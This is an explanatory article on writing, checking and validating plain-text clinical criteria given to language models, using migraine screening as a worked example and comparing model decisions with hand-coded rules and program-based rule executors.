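# Plain-text clinical rules in language model prompts: how to write, check, maintain and validate them

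## What plain-text clinical rules are and what they are meant to replace

A plain-text clinical rule is a medical criterion or decision that an expert writes in ordinary language and gives to a large language model. A large language model is a program, trained on text, that writes a reply to the instructions and documents it is given. The rule might describe a disease, the conditions for a referral or the requirements for joining a clinical trial. The model receives the rule with one patient's record and returns a judgment, usually with the passages of the record that support it. The rule, the record and any other instructions make up the *prompt*.

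Clinicians already write such rules in daily work. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, studied Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that lets clinicians give a language model written tasks about one patient's record. Over 11 months, 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks, and 19.1% of the tasks contained conditional decision rules (thresholds, if/then instructions or eligibility logic). One user attached a trial's inclusion and exclusion criteria and asked whether the patient qualified. Other rules were simpler, such as an instruction to leave cancer out of a summary if the patient had none. A language model identified which tasks contained rules, and the Duke team did not measure its accuracy. The figure is evidence that clinicians readily write conditional instructions, but it is not evidence about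 diagnosis, because Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment.

### How the approach works

The expert first breaks a decision into criteria, each a single condition that a reader of the record can judge met, not met or not documented. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) does this with guidelines for headache, lower back pain and suspected prostate cancer. The system asks a model a yes/no question about each criterion, for example whether the patient has a thunderclap headache (a sudden, extremely severe one). Some diagnoses need several features. Migraine requires at least two of three, so the system asks about each feature separately and counts the positive answers.

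Here is an invented example of the same shape. The expert writes:

> Screen for migraine. The screen is positive if the patient has at least two of these three features: nausea or vomiting with the headaches; discomfort from light during the headaches; at least one day of work or study lost to headache in the past three months. For each feature answer "met", "not met" or "not documented", and quote the sentence that supports the answer.

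The patient's record contains this note:

> 34-year-old teacher. Throbbing headaches about twice a month since spring. Feels sick with them but does not vomit. Missed two days of work last month because of the pain. Neurological examination normal.

A correct output would be:

| Criterion | Judgment | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea or vomiting | Met | "Feels sick with them but does not vomit." |
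| Discomfort from light | Not documented | None |
| Lost day of work or study | Met | "Missed two days of work last month because of the pain." |
| Screen (two of three) | Positive | |

A doctor can check this against the note in seconds, but even this small case requires interpretation. The model has to take "feels sick" as nausea and treat sensitivity to light as unknown rather than absent, because the note does not mention it. If the teacher had lost no work, one criterion would be met, one not met and one unknown, and the rule does not specify what to do in that case.

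The counting at the end needs no interpretation. The model can do it, and so can a rule executor, which is ordinary program code that combines the judged criteria into a decision. The system in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses a rule executor that follows the same decision path whenever its inputs are identical.

### Hand-coded rules

Programmers and doctors were writing medical rules for computers long before language models. The best-known early system is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It used if/then rules. Under one rule, if a patient had bacterial meningitis, the only evidence available was circumstantial, and the patient was receiving corticosteroids, then the organism might be *E. coli* (with a weight of 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). The weights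 combined probability with a judgment of how serious it would be to miss the organism.

Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted a simple, uniform format that would be easy to modify and a program that could explain its advice. A doctor who typed WHY in answer to a question saw the rule the program was trying to apply, and typing WHY again showed the goal behind that rule. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists compare MYCIN's drug choices with those of nine human prescribers in ten meningitis cases, without knowing which were which. MYCIN's advice was respectable, with an acceptability rating of 65%.

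MYCIN could not read a patient's notes, however. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows the program asking questions and the doctor typing the answers. The doctor therefore did all the interpreting, including deciding whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. Later rule systems could use the coded parts of an electronic record, such as diagnosis codes and laboratory values, but *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* points out that clinical notes hold relevant information that those fields lack.

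Two formal languages continued the hand-coded approach. Arden Syntax is a standard for writing single medical decisions, typically alerts and reminders, as small program modules. PROforma describes a whole guideline as a network of tasks and decisions that a computer can execute. With both, somebody still has to translate the medicine into code. Kaiser and Marcos (2016), in *Leveraging workflow control patterns in the domain of clinical practice guidelines*, call this work complex and labour-intensive even with good editing tools, because it requires both clinical and technical skill. They cite an earlier comparison in which mixed teams of clinicians and technical staff produced better computer versions of guidelines than either group did alone. The guidelines themselves add to the difficulty, because they can contain logical gaps and contradictions and they assume a reader with years of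 medical training. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), on the guidelines of England's national health advisory body, reports that no automatic method of conversion is yet in wide use.

Plain-text rules do not have to be translated into code, but the gaps in the guideline remain. A language model will return an answer even when the guideline doesn't cover the case, whereas a programmer would have had to stop and ask someone.

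### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier works without written rules. Its developers collect cases with known labels, such as discharge summaries from patients who did and did not have a disease, and fit a model that outputs a class or a probability for new cases. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis* that the deep-learning classifiers that predate language models need extensive labelled data and serve only the task they were built for. If the definition of the disease changes, the developers may have to label cases again. An expert who disagrees with the model can't correct it by editing a written rule.

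Classifiers are *opaque* when nobody can read their workings as reasons. Researchers have tried to explain their predictions with tools that estimate, after the fact, how much each word of the input contributed. One tool, LIME, removes words at random and measures how the prediction changes. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a classifier that predicted whether a hospital stay would exceed the median. The classifier was fitted to 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. They collected the ten highest-ranked words from each of 20 summaries, and the most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and". Deleting the top one or two words usually lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, but words beyond the first three or four made little difference, even though LIME also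 listed them as influential. Because LIME samples at random, a second run on the same summary can produce a different list.

Miok and colleagues also fed the classifier 500 mangled versions of an invented note, some close to nonsense, and it gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. This is weaker evidence than the word lists, because the note described a woman with chest pain and the classifier had been fitted only to patients with kidney stones, so even the intact note was unlike the ones it was fitted to. The word lists come from one tool and one small dataset, and they bear only on whether the classifier's predictions can be explained, not on whether they are accurate.

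### What a list of rules leaves out

Plain-text rules are meant to combine the readability of MYCIN's rules with a classifier's ability to work from free text. MYCIN's developers found that readability alone was of limited use for teaching. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Experts had supplied the rules, so in theory students could learn from them, but the rules explained very little. Clancey analyzed the reasons in a widely read 1983 journal article.

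Its central example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 on why so simple a rule was so hard to understand. The drug settles in growing bones and teeth and permanently blackens the teeth, which people don't want. None of this is in the rule, and a user who asked MYCIN for its reasons got only the rule back. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a later edition of the article, Clancey writes that the justifications "lie outside of the rule base".

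The experts left out the steps between a child's age and the advice because those steps are the same for every child. A working doctor doesn't need to go through them, and many doctors could not readily supply them when asked. The rules also didn't show why they were in a particular order. MYCIN checked whether a patient had meningitis before checking whether it was bacterial because an author had sensibly arranged the conditions from the general to the particular. Elsewhere, the program considered one possibility before another only because someone had entered that rule first. A list of the rules that fired doesn't show which of these reasons explains the order.

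Clancey argued that someone who knows the reason for a rule knows when to break it. If the infection may kill the child and tetracycline would cure it, discoloured teeth are worth accepting. He also argued that leaving out the reasons makes rules harder to maintain. MYCIN's designers meant its rules to be easy to modify, but people who had not written them found them hard to change, and reorganising them for a successor program took many hours of consultation with the original authors.

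Clancey argued that a rule's justification should go far enough to reach something the reader already understands. He conceded that an explanation can always go a level deeper, and explaining the tetracycline rule leads quickly into chemistry. A decade later, he made the more modest claim that a written justification does not prove a rule correct, but lets later readers see why someone wrote it and helps them improve it.

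A prompt that only lists criteria leaves out the reasons for them, as MYCIN's rule base did. In ordinary language, the expert can easily add the reason and its source in the next sentence, whereas MYCIN's format had no place for them. A language model could probably supply the point about teeth unaided, because medical textbooks contain it. But it could not supply the reason for a threshold that a local committee chose to suit its own laboratory, and it might well give a plausible reason instead.

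### Three meanings of "auditable"

Supporters of plain-text rules often call them auditable. This can mean that people can read the instructions, that each run leaves an inspectable record, or that the reasons in the model's output are the ones that produced its answer. A system can have any of these properties without the others.

A reviewer can read what the expert asked for in a plain-text rule, because the expert's text is the instruction, but has to run the rule on real records to learn what the model does with it. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) worked for eight months with seven cancer research teams that wrote specifications for a model to extract facts from patient notes. The clinicians knew how they would find the facts themselves, but in 12 of 14 tasks they met barriers in getting the model to do the same, often because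 the task depended on which notes to trust or on the timing of events. Sivaraman and colleagues concluded that the prompts were less interpretable and less controllable than people often assume.

Each run is recorded only if someone builds software to do it. Deng and colleagues' system logs every question, answer and branch. At Duke, the log of each run of a saved prompt includes the response and its citations, so staff can retest a prompt after the model changes or find users a defect may have affected. But a security review before the wide launch found that the audit logs were not yet independently verifiable, and Yeh and colleagues report that the team had to reroute them.

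*Faithfulness*, meaning whether the stated reasons are the real ones, is the hardest of the three questions to settle. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* warns that a model's output can be fluent and convincing while the reasoning behind it is incomplete or has no support in the case. In the migraine example, the sentence about missed work is in the note word for word, but the model might still have returned a positive screen because "throbbing headaches" so often accompanies a diagnosis of migraine in its training text. Checking the quotation would not reveal this. MYCIN had the opposite weakness, because it could not justify the rules it displayed, even though they had produced its advice. A language model can justify almost anything, so its developers have to show by experiment that the justification played a part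 in the answer.

### Measuring whether the decisions are right

A system could be auditable in all these senses and still give wrong answers, so its developers also have to count its errors. They do this by scoring its answers against a *reference standard*, a diagnosis or label that expert reviewers usually set, but experts do not always agree. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* reports that an earlier study of MYCIN was hard to interpret partly because the specialists differed over the best treatment for each test case.

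Suppose that a rule screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the condition by the reference standard. The counts are invented:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 90 of 100 (90%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 900 (95%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 90 of 135 (about 67%).

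Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same rule, with the same sensitivity and specificity, is used to screen 10,000 patients of whom 100 have the condition, it still flags 90 of those 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 others. Only about 15% of the flagged patients have the condition, so a clinic that follows up every flag will spend most of its effort on people who do not have it.

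Sensitivity alone can be just as misleading. Deng and colleagues report perfect sensitivity for referral decisions under all three of their guidelines, using short case descriptions written by another language model. All 99 back-pain cases called for a referral, so a program that referred everyone would also have had perfect sensitivity, and specificity could not be calculated. Five of the 96 prostate cases did not call for a referral.

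## Writing diagnostic criteria that a model can apply

The number of errors a system makes depends partly on how the expert wrote the rule. Drafting involves, in rough order, choosing a source, splitting it into single criteria, fixing the thresholds and time windows, deciding what counts as evidence in a patient's record, settling exclusions and conflicts, and requiring a verdict and a quotation for each criterion. ID Migraine, a short migraine questionnaire, is simple enough to follow through all of these steps, but it still offers many chances for error.

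### Choosing the source

Patients fill in ID Migraine themselves. In *A self-administered screener for migraine in primary care*, Lipton, Dodick and colleagues (2003) asked 563 patients nine questions. The patients had come for routine appointments and reported headaches in the past three months. A headache expert then fully evaluated 451 of them. Three of the questions, on nausea, sensitivity to light and disability, worked best together, and the screen is positive if the patient answers yes to at least two. Its sensitivity was 81%, its specificity 75% and its positive predictive value 93%. The predictive value is high because most of these patients had migraine (about four in five, judging from the other figures).

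The instruction "Screen for migraine" does not specify the ID Migraine questionnaire. A systematic review, *Diagnostic and classification tools for chronic headache disorders*, found 18 tools for migraine and no question common to all of them. Naming the tool still leaves the wording open, because ID Migraine circulates in several versions. *Migraine among medical students in Kuwait University* gives all three questions in full, including whether light bothered the patient during headaches "a lot more than when you do not have headaches". The version on the National Headache Foundation's *headache tests* page drops the comparison. *Household fuel use and migraine among Chinese adults* reverses the question, so that it is about sensitivity to light "when you do not have a headache".

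That last study also had no answers to the ID Migraine questions in its data. It classified anyone who reported both stomach pain and a headache at the time of the survey as having migraine, but still cited the ID Migraine sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 75%. Those figures come from patients' answers to the published questions, and the accuracy of a different rule must be measured separately, even if it has the same name. *The validation of the Hungarian version of the ID-migraine questionnaire* also points out that the developers of the original screen stressed that it is not a diagnostic instrument by itself.

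The safest course is to copy the criteria from the original publication into the prompt. If the prompt only names the guideline, the model relies on whatever it learned about it in training, and a reader of the prompt can't see the criteria. *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) advises clinicians to refer to current guidelines by name, as in "According to the 2023 ADA guidelines" (ADA is the American Diabetes Association). That may be enough for a one-off question whose answer a doctor will check, but it is not enough for a rule.

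### A vague rule and a note it misreads

Suppose that the expert has chosen ID Migraine and writes:

> Decide whether this patient screens positive for migraine. The screen is positive if at least two of nausea, light sensitivity and disability are present.

An invented patient's record contains this:

> 14 May 2026. 41-year-old bookkeeper. Dull headaches two or three times a month since January. Denies nausea with headaches; metformin upset her stomach in March. Light has bothered her since eye surgery last year, no more during headaches than at other times. Mother had migraine with vomiting.
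>
> Copied from visit of 3 June 2025: Missed two days of work last month because of headache.

A model could find all three features here by taking nausea from the metformin sentence or the mother's vomiting, light sensitivity from the eye surgery, and disability from the copied sentence. A good model might well avoid these mistakes, but the rule doesn't forbid them, so a reviewer who disagreed with the answer couldn't cite the rule against it.

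### Splitting the source into single criteria

ID Migraine is already split into separate decisions, but with a longer guideline the expert has to find the decisions in paragraphs of prose. *MedGuideX* (2026), which turns guidelines into program code, extracts the same items from every recommendation: the patients it covers, the clinical condition, the action, the exceptions and the grade of evidence, if there is one. A person drafting criteria by hand could use the same list.

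Pasting in the whole guideline is not a reliable substitute for this work. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models a full guideline and a short case that could be resolved from the guideline alone. The models reached the right outcome in 58% to 76% of cases. When they had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time, the best model was right in 45% of cases. Another model had written the cases and the reference answers, so part of the shortfall may be due to flaws in the test, although a check of material from 500 guidelines found problems in fewer than 1% of the cases.

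Chen and colleagues did not test whether splitting the guideline would have helped. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, came closer. They looked for seven red flags, signs that a headache may have a dangerous cause, in 90 published case reports. Their measure was F1, which combines sensitivity (researchers in this field call it recall) with positive predictive value (precision):

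F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both parts are high. Correctly leaving a patient unflagged earns nothing.

Wu and colleagues compared a bare question about a red flag, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache, with a prompt that also gave a definition and a list of phrases that indicate it. When a single prompt covered all seven red flags, adding the definitions lowered F1 in all five models, by 0.01 to 0.05. When each red flag was checked in a separate call, the same definitions raised F1 in all five, by 0.04 to 0.22. The models were small, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle a long combined prompt better. The best F1 was 0.605, which Wu and colleagues consider too low for clinical use.

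### Thresholds, units and time windows

If a rule leaves out a threshold, the model will supply one. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) describes a prompt for finding heart and lung symptoms in notes with Llama 3.3-70B. One version listed tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat, without a heart-rate threshold. The model reported it in a patient with a heart rate of 90 beats a minute, although doctors usually set the threshold at 100. A later version included an instruction to ignore findings with numerical values, but the model's most frequent errors on new notes were still findings inferred from numbers, chiefly raised or lowered blood pressure.

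An expert's rule that depends on a measurement needs to include the number and the unit, since the same blood glucose level is 7 in millimoles per litre and 126 in milligrams per decilitre. It also needs to specify which reading to use if there are several.

Criteria that involve time need the same care. A patient who fills in ID Migraine counts back three months from that day, but a record has many dates, so the expert has to name one, most naturally the date of the visit. For the bookkeeper, the window then runs from 14 February to 14 May 2026, and the work she missed in 2025 falls outside it. The published question about disability also refers to a limit lasting "at least 1 day", which leaves open whether going home at noon counts. Somebody has to decide, and should mark the decision as local so that later readers don't mistake it for part of the validated screen.

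### What counts as evidence

Unlike a patient filling in a questionnaire, who answers every question, a doctor writing a note records what seemed relevant. This can include symptoms the patient does not have, illnesses in the family and passages from earlier visits, and the rule has to tell the model how to handle each of them.

Bai and colleagues show how much such instructions can matter. Their first prompt only described the task. The model found 92% of the symptoms that human annotators had marked, but on average 62% of what it listed was wrong. For example, under a version that did not yet forbid inference, it read "congested respirations" as a cough. Over several rounds they added a list of codes with definitions, told the model to leave out symptoms the patient denied and to report only what the note stated, and split the work between two calls. F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.86. A filter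 that deleted entries containing words such as "possible" and "implied" raised F1 to 0.90.

These scores come from the same 93 notes used to develop the prompts. Each round changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one instruction helped. On 500 new notes, with a stricter method of counting, the same model scored 0.73. A newer model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 0.88 with the same prompts.

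A model told not to infer may miss symptoms that a note describes only indirectly. If a patient lies down with the curtains drawn during every headache, most doctors would take that as sensitivity to light, but the model might not. The expert can list the phrases that count as equivalent, but the list may then conflict with the definition. Wu and colleagues defined thunderclap headache as severe pain that comes on suddenly and peaks within an hour. Their list of phrases indicating it nevertheless included "worst headache ever experienced", which would also fit a headache that built up over two days.

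If the patient's record doesn't mention a criterion, the rule has to allow a third verdict, "not documented", and state what happens when a criterion gets it.

### Exclusions, conflicts and the repaired rule

Rules conflict when one patient satisfies two of them. A patient with two of the three migraine features may also have had a thunderclap headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the urgent finding has to win. The expert also needs to state which note prevails when two disagree. With these points settled, the migraine rule might read:

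> Source: ID Migraine (2003), reworded for use on clinic notes.
>
> Apply this rule to patients who had a headache in the three months up to the visit date. Count only events from those three months. Date an event by when it happened, even if the text was copied into a later note.
>
> If the patient had a sudden severe headache that peaked within one hour, answer "urgent review", whatever the result below. (Local addition, because a positive migraine screen must not delay the search for a bleed.)
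>
> 1. Nausea: the patient felt nauseated or sick in the stomach with the headaches.
> 2. Light: light bothered the patient much more during headaches than between them.
> 3. Disability: headache limited the patient's ability to work, study or do necessary tasks for at least one day. (Local decision: a working day cut short counts.)
>
> Use statements about the patient, not about relatives. Answer "met" if the notes state the criterion, "not met" if they deny it and "not documented" if they do not settle it. Do not infer a symptom from a diagnosis or a prescription. If two notes disagree about the same period, use the later one.
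>
> Give a verdict for each criterion and quote the sentence that supports it. The screen is positive if at least two criteria are met, negative if at least two are not met, and otherwise undetermined.

For the bookkeeper, the two versions compare as follows:

| Criterion | Possible under the vague rule | Correct under the repaired rule | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | Present | Not met | "Denies nausea with headaches" |
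| Light | Present | Not met | "no more during headaches than at other times" |
| Disability | Present | Not documented | None |
| Screen | Positive | Negative | |

The note doesn't mention disability, but this doesn't change the result because two criteria have already failed. If the note hadn't mentioned light either, the result would be undetermined and it would be sensible to ask her. A wrong quotation often shows which line of the rule needs work.

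The repaired rule is clearer than the vague one, but nobody has measured its accuracy. It applies a questionnaire designed for patients to what doctors happened to write down, so the questionnaire's published sensitivity and specificity no longer hold.

### CPGPrompt's results on three guidelines

CPGPrompt, which Deng and colleagues built for headache, back pain and prostate cancer, is a fuller test of criteria in this form. A model first converted each guideline into a tree of questions. People then checked the trees and found small faults. The model sometimes miscounted how many features a diagnosis required, combined separate assessments, or failed to treat a condition about time as a condition. Deng and colleagues corrected these faults by changing the prompt and generating the tree again.

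GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then worked through the trees one yes/no question at a time. It did this five times for each of the 323 model-written case descriptions, or vignettes. Deng and colleagues scored whether the system correctly decided to refer the patient and whether it chose the exact action in the guideline. For comparison, the fourth column below gives the F1 of a program that refers everybody, calculated from their case counts.

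| Guideline | Vignettes (no referral needed) | F1, refer or not | F1 if everyone is referred | F1, exact pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 128 (30) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Back pain | 99 (0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Prostate cancer | 96 (5) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for headache, 0.47 for the exact pathway and 0.85 for the lowest referral score. The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the other results, because this system caught every referral in the vignettes, and any system that does so scores at least 0.87.

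We therefore learn little from the referral scores. For headache, a precision of 0.82 means the system referred 21 or 22 of the 30 patients who did not need a referral. The pathway scores are more informative, though unstable for headache. Deng and colleagues gave every action equal weight when averaging F1. With 24 actions for 128 vignettes, a few mistakes on a rare action can noticeably change the average.

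Negation caused most of the problems with the headache vignettes. One describes a 55-year-old woman at a routine examination who denies any weakness, sensory disturbance or new headaches. Notes like this mention danger signs in order to rule them out. The tree asks about the most urgent signs first and a single yes ends the run, so one misread denial is enough to send her to a specialist. On the headache vignettes where no condition in the guideline applied, F1 for the exact pathway was 0.06. The system was answering yes/no questions about what the notes contained, so each unnecessary referral means that it answered at least one of them wrongly, although Deng and colleagues call this a cautious strategy that puts safety first. The system had less trouble with prostate cancer because many of the criteria are laboratory thresholds, such as a PSA (a blood marker) of at least 20 micrograms per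 litre. It got all five of the no-referral prostate cases right, which is encouraging, but five is a small sample.

GPT-4o sometimes failed to combine the time-related phrases in the back pain guideline correctly. The guideline distinguishes a first episode of pain that began within 12 weeks from pain that began within 12 weeks and is "not improving after 1–6 weeks". This wording may be partly responsible, because a patient five weeks into a first episode with no improvement fits both descriptions. A drafter would need to add which one takes precedence.

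Synthetic vignettes are also a lenient test. A model wrote them from the same trees that the system later followed, so they would repeat any errors in how the trees represented the guidelines. Deng and colleagues' sample prompt for the simplest headache cases included instructions to name the condition outright and leave out confusing symptoms, yet the system's pathway F1 on those cases was only 0.51. Three clinicians reviewed 30 of the vignettes and found them sound, but none of the vignettes was a real note, and real notes have gaps and copied paragraphs.

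### Letting a model draft the rules

Drafting rules takes up expensive clinical time, which a model might save. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rules with the 41 rules of PiMS, a system for monitoring COVID-19 patients. Senior clinicians wrote the PiMS rules, which classify the symptoms and measurements that patients send in as red, amber, green or uncertain. Sivasothy and colleagues had eight models write rules, applied those rules to 3,277 assessments from 109 patients and counted how often the results matched those of the PiMS rules.

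When the prompt did not list the variables to use, the drafts were poor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 left out sore throat and runny nose, and the six drafts that could be compared with PiMS agreed with it on 2% to 26% of assessments. When the prompt listed the variables, average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the model and the style of prompt. Individual drafts varied more widely, with agreement ranging from 2% to 85% across ten runs of one prompt on Claude 4 Sonnet. Grok-4 was the most consistent of the models that performed well, with agreement between 75% and 89% when it built its rules over several prompts. The drafts also tended not to mark incomplete data as uncertain. Sivasothy and colleagues think an explicit instruction could partly fix this.

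Two competent teams of doctors would also have written different rules, so a model that disagrees with PiMS is not always wrong. The models had no guideline to work from and no prior exposure to the PiMS rules, so the experiment mostly measured how well they could predict one hospital group's decisions.

Models do better when they draft rules from an existing text. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Claude Opus 4.5 converted guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into 96 formal rules, and three clinicians compared each rule with its source. They judged most of the rules correct and found very little invented content. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model also had trouble with sequence, and never managed to express that a scan should come before draining a bile duct. On 20 invented patients, the recommendations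 from the pancreatic cancer rules had an F1 of 0.825.

A missing "urgent" is easy to overlook because the rule reads well without it. The reviewer should start from the guideline and look for each of its conditions in the draft, though this is slower than reading the draft and asking whether it seems right. It also helps to have the model produce several drafts from the same text. Where they differ, the guideline may be ambiguous, and a clinician should settle the point before work on the rule continues.

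### Criteria that rest on clinical judgment

Some parts of a guideline cannot be written as if/then rules. *MedGuideX* discards recommendations that its developers' model cannot express as a condition and an action. The conversion of the NICE guidelines produced no rule for a statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a certain scan. This omission matters little because the statement advises an organisation, but leaving out something that concerns the patient is more serious. The drafter should keep a list of what was left out, because a reader who sees only the finished rules cannot tell that anything is missing.

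The harder criteria look like conditions but depend on a doctor's impression. One example, from Deng and colleagues' prostate material, is "suspicious low back pain such as that associated with reproducible percussion tenderness" (pain when the doctor taps the spine). An expert could reduce this to the tenderness alone, which a model could check easily, but the rule would then miss pain that worries a doctor for another reason, such as being severe and worse at night. The expert could instead keep the word "suspicious" and add examples of pain that does and doesn't qualify. That preserves more of the meaning but leaves the judgment to the model, and different models may judge the same case differently. Deng and colleagues found such cases consistently difficult and suggest that the problem may be inherent in working from guidelines. In the COVID-19 study, too, healthy patients were easy to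 identify, but the boundary between moderate and severe risk was unclear.

A third option is to ask whether a clinician recorded the judgment, for example whether the notes describe the back pain as suspicious. The criterion then tests a fact about the record, which the model can quote, rather than an impression. This works for sorting patients whom a doctor has already assessed, but it cannot find patients whose pain nobody thought suspicious, and the rule may have been meant to catch those patients.

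## Choosing whether the model or a program applies the logic

The repaired migraine rule ends in a count, which either the model or a rule executor can do. The choice hardly seems to matter with three criteria, but guidelines chain many such steps together, and a model can make mistakes in those steps even when it has the patient's facts right.

Developers have three main options. They can give the model the rule and the record and let it decide. They can have the model judge each criterion and have a rule executor combine the judgments. Or they can have a model translate the guideline into program code once, before the system is used with any patients, and have experts check the code.

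| Design | What an auditor can inspect | What an edit involves |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | The prompt, the answer, and whatever reasons and quotations the model returns | Changing a sentence, then rerunning old cases, because any part of the decision may shift |
| The model judges criteria and an executor combines them | A verdict and a quotation for each criterion, and the exact steps from the verdicts to the decision | Rewording a criterion, which a clinician can do, or changing the combining code, which leaves the verdicts as they were |
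| A model translates the guideline into code and experts check it | The same, plus a fixed program that reviewers can compare with the guideline in advance | Changing the code, or translating the passage again and checking it again |

Even after the rules are translated into code, daily use still requires extracting any facts that are in free-text notes, usually with a language model.

For the migraine rule, the executor's logic would be:

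> If the sudden severe headache is "met", return "urgent review".
> Otherwise, if at least two features are "met", return "positive".
> Otherwise, if at least two features are "not met", return "negative".
> Otherwise, return "undetermined".

Writing the logic as code exposes a gap. If the notes don't make clear whether the patient had a sudden severe headache, this code moves on to the migraine count. The plain-text rule doesn't cover the case either, but the gap is easy to miss there because the model still returns an answer. A careful clinician would probably want a fifth line telling the staff to ask the patient.

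Models are also less consistent than an executor. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on Australian clinical rules and ran one model twice with identical settings, including the setting meant to minimise randomness. The two runs differed on 8 of 284 answers (2.8%). An executor adds no variation of its own, though it can't prevent this kind of variation in the verdicts.

### Whether a better prompt can replace the executor

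*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (October 2026) tests this choice most directly, using a lung cancer system called MedDEx. In MedDEx, a model reads the record and fills in a structured list of facts, such as tumour type, mutations, earlier treatment and how far the cancer has spread. Code then works out the stage and picks one of nine treatment scenarios, and the model writes a treatment plan within that scenario.

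The rules for picking a scenario are short, but their order matters. If the cancer has spread, the executor first checks for a driver alteration (a mutation that drives the tumour's growth and that a drug may be able to target), then checks whether the cancer has progressed after earlier treatment, and then whether there are only a few metastases. If the cancer has not spread, it checks whether curative surgery is complete, then chooses by the tumour's size and extent and by which lymph nodes are involved.

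MedDEx's developers gave a model and the executor the same patient facts and reference stage. They compared the scenario each chose with the one implied by the treating clinician's plan, then tried a series of improvements to the model's prompt. The figures are percentages of patients.

| How the scenario was chosen | Exact scenario, all patients | Exact, cancer not spread | Exact, cancer spread | Right broad group |
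|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of scenarios | 38.3 | 69.4 | 4.9 | 54.4 |
| With the guideline's entry rules added verbatim | 59.5 | 69.2 | 49.1 | 75.2 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 58.3 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 94.2 |
| With nine worked examples | 35.4 | 58.2 | 11.0 | 93.3 |
| With a majority vote over five answers | 36.1 | 58.2 | 12.5 | 93.3 |
| With answers restricted to a fixed format, no reasoning | 12.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 51.7 |
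| Rule executor | 79.9 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 94.2 |

Writing the entry rules into the prompt helped most, adding 21 points. Nearly all of the gain was in patients whose cancer had spread, for whom the model with only a list had almost never picked the right scenario. Reasoning step by step did not improve exact agreement, but it helped the model do as well as the executor at picking the broad group of scenarios. The model usually picked the right group and then the wrong scenario within it. The worked examples made exact agreement much worse, even though the developers had labelled them with the executor's decisions.

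The executor's advantage over the best prompt was largest in metastatic disease, where it agreed with the clinician's plan in 87% of cases, compared with 52% for the prompt. For patients whose cancer had not spread, its lead was about four percentage points.

These results come with two large reservations. MedDEx tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models a hospital could buy in late 2026. The collapse to 12% under a restricted answer format suggests that the model is very sensitive to the form of a prompt, and a stronger model might not be. MedDEx used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help write the executor's code, but did not test either as the decision-maker.

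The reference labels are also imperfect, because a keyword program inferred each scenario from the clinician's written plan. If the clinician departed from the guideline for a good reason, such as the patient's wishes, an executor that followed the guideline correctly would still be marked wrong. The 79.9% therefore measures agreement with clinical practice, and the remaining fifth is an unknown mixture of executor errors, keyword errors and justified departures from the guideline.

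The choice of scenario also affected the final treatment plan less than the table might suggest, presumably because plans for neighbouring scenarios have much in common. When the developers replaced the executor with the model choosing from the bare list, agreement between the final plan and the clinician's fell by 4.7 points with the reference stage supplied, and by 3.2 points when the system had to work from the record.

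### What the executor needs from the model

In the comparison above, the executor received the reference stage. When MedDEx had to work out the stage from the record, agreement on the scenario was 67.0%. The developers then removed the executor's inputs one after another without changing its rules. Agreement fell to 65.3% without the code that calculates the stage, to 54.5% when they also removed the separate model call that collects evidence about the stage, and to 24.7% when they also removed the structured list of facts. At that point, the executor was working from a free-text description of the patient and the model's own guess at the stage.

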